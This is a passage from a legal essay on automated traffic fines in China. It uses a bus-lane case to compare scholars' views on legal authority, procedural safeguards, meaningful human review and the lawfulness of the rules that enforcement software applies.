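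Fu's requirements would therefore vary with the type of fine. If every car in the bus lane owed the same fixed sum and the law allowed no exceptions, Fu's lightest requirement might apply, although few drivers would knowingly consent to a fine. If the police could choose between a warning and a range of fines, or had to judge whether an excuse was good, the software would exercise some of their discretion. A system that learned from thousands of photographs to recognise drivers holding phones, and then fined them, would fall under Fu's strictest requirement. Li would want new legal authority for all three, because in each case software replaces an official who imposes a burden.

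Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, pays more attention to the decision process itself. Zhang accepts that software makes regulation faster and more consistent, and keeps an official's bias or temper out of it, but would remedy its faults by building legal safeguards into the design. The system should tell the driver her rights and stop at a fixed point to hear her before it decides. She should be able to refuse an automated decision. The agency should audit and test the software, have people check its results, explain how it works, and keep records for tracing errors.

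These safeguards would help the driver more directly than a new statute. The software would send her the photograph and the proposed fine, give her a chance to mention the ambulance, and pass her reply to an officer. Under Fu's approach, the system could be fully authorised and still ignore her excuse. But safeguards can't supply legal authority that the police never had, and an agency that designs its own safeguards may design weak ones. A lawful automatic fine therefore needs both legal authority and safeguards. Article 35 of the scholars' draft would add some support for Zhang's right of refusal, but it places the duty on the AI provider, which fits poorly if the police bought the software from a company. The draft deals with AI in public administration separately, as one of nine special uses.

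Human checks can also become a formality. Shi Lidong's (2022) study of automated policing in China, *自动化行政中的人工干预机制*, concluded that the equipment had come to control officers as well as citizens. An officer with 600 photographs to approve in an hour will approve nearly all of them. Shi wants human intervention to be part of the system's basic design, on a par with its data and algorithms. For the bus lane, that could mean sending officers only the doubtful photographs, such as those showing an ambulance, and giving them enough time to look at them.

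Even if the driver gets a fair hearing, the rule the system applied may itself be unlawful or unfair. 唐安然 (Tang Anran, 2025) argues that Chinese scholars have concentrated on fixing procedure and neglected the content of the rules that automated systems apply. A machine-learning system applies the same learned standard to every case it decides, so it works partly like legislation. Tang wants closer review of whether those standards are lawful and strike a fair balance between public power and private rights.

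If the police have set the software to treat every entry into the bus lane as an offence, the next person who makes way for an ambulance will still be fined even if the driver wins her case. Her suit would be administrative litigation, the field in which Feng once worked as an assistant judge. Under Chinese law, a person who challenges an agency's decision can also ask the court to review some of the lower-ranking documents the agency relied on, but a setting inside a computer program may not count as one.
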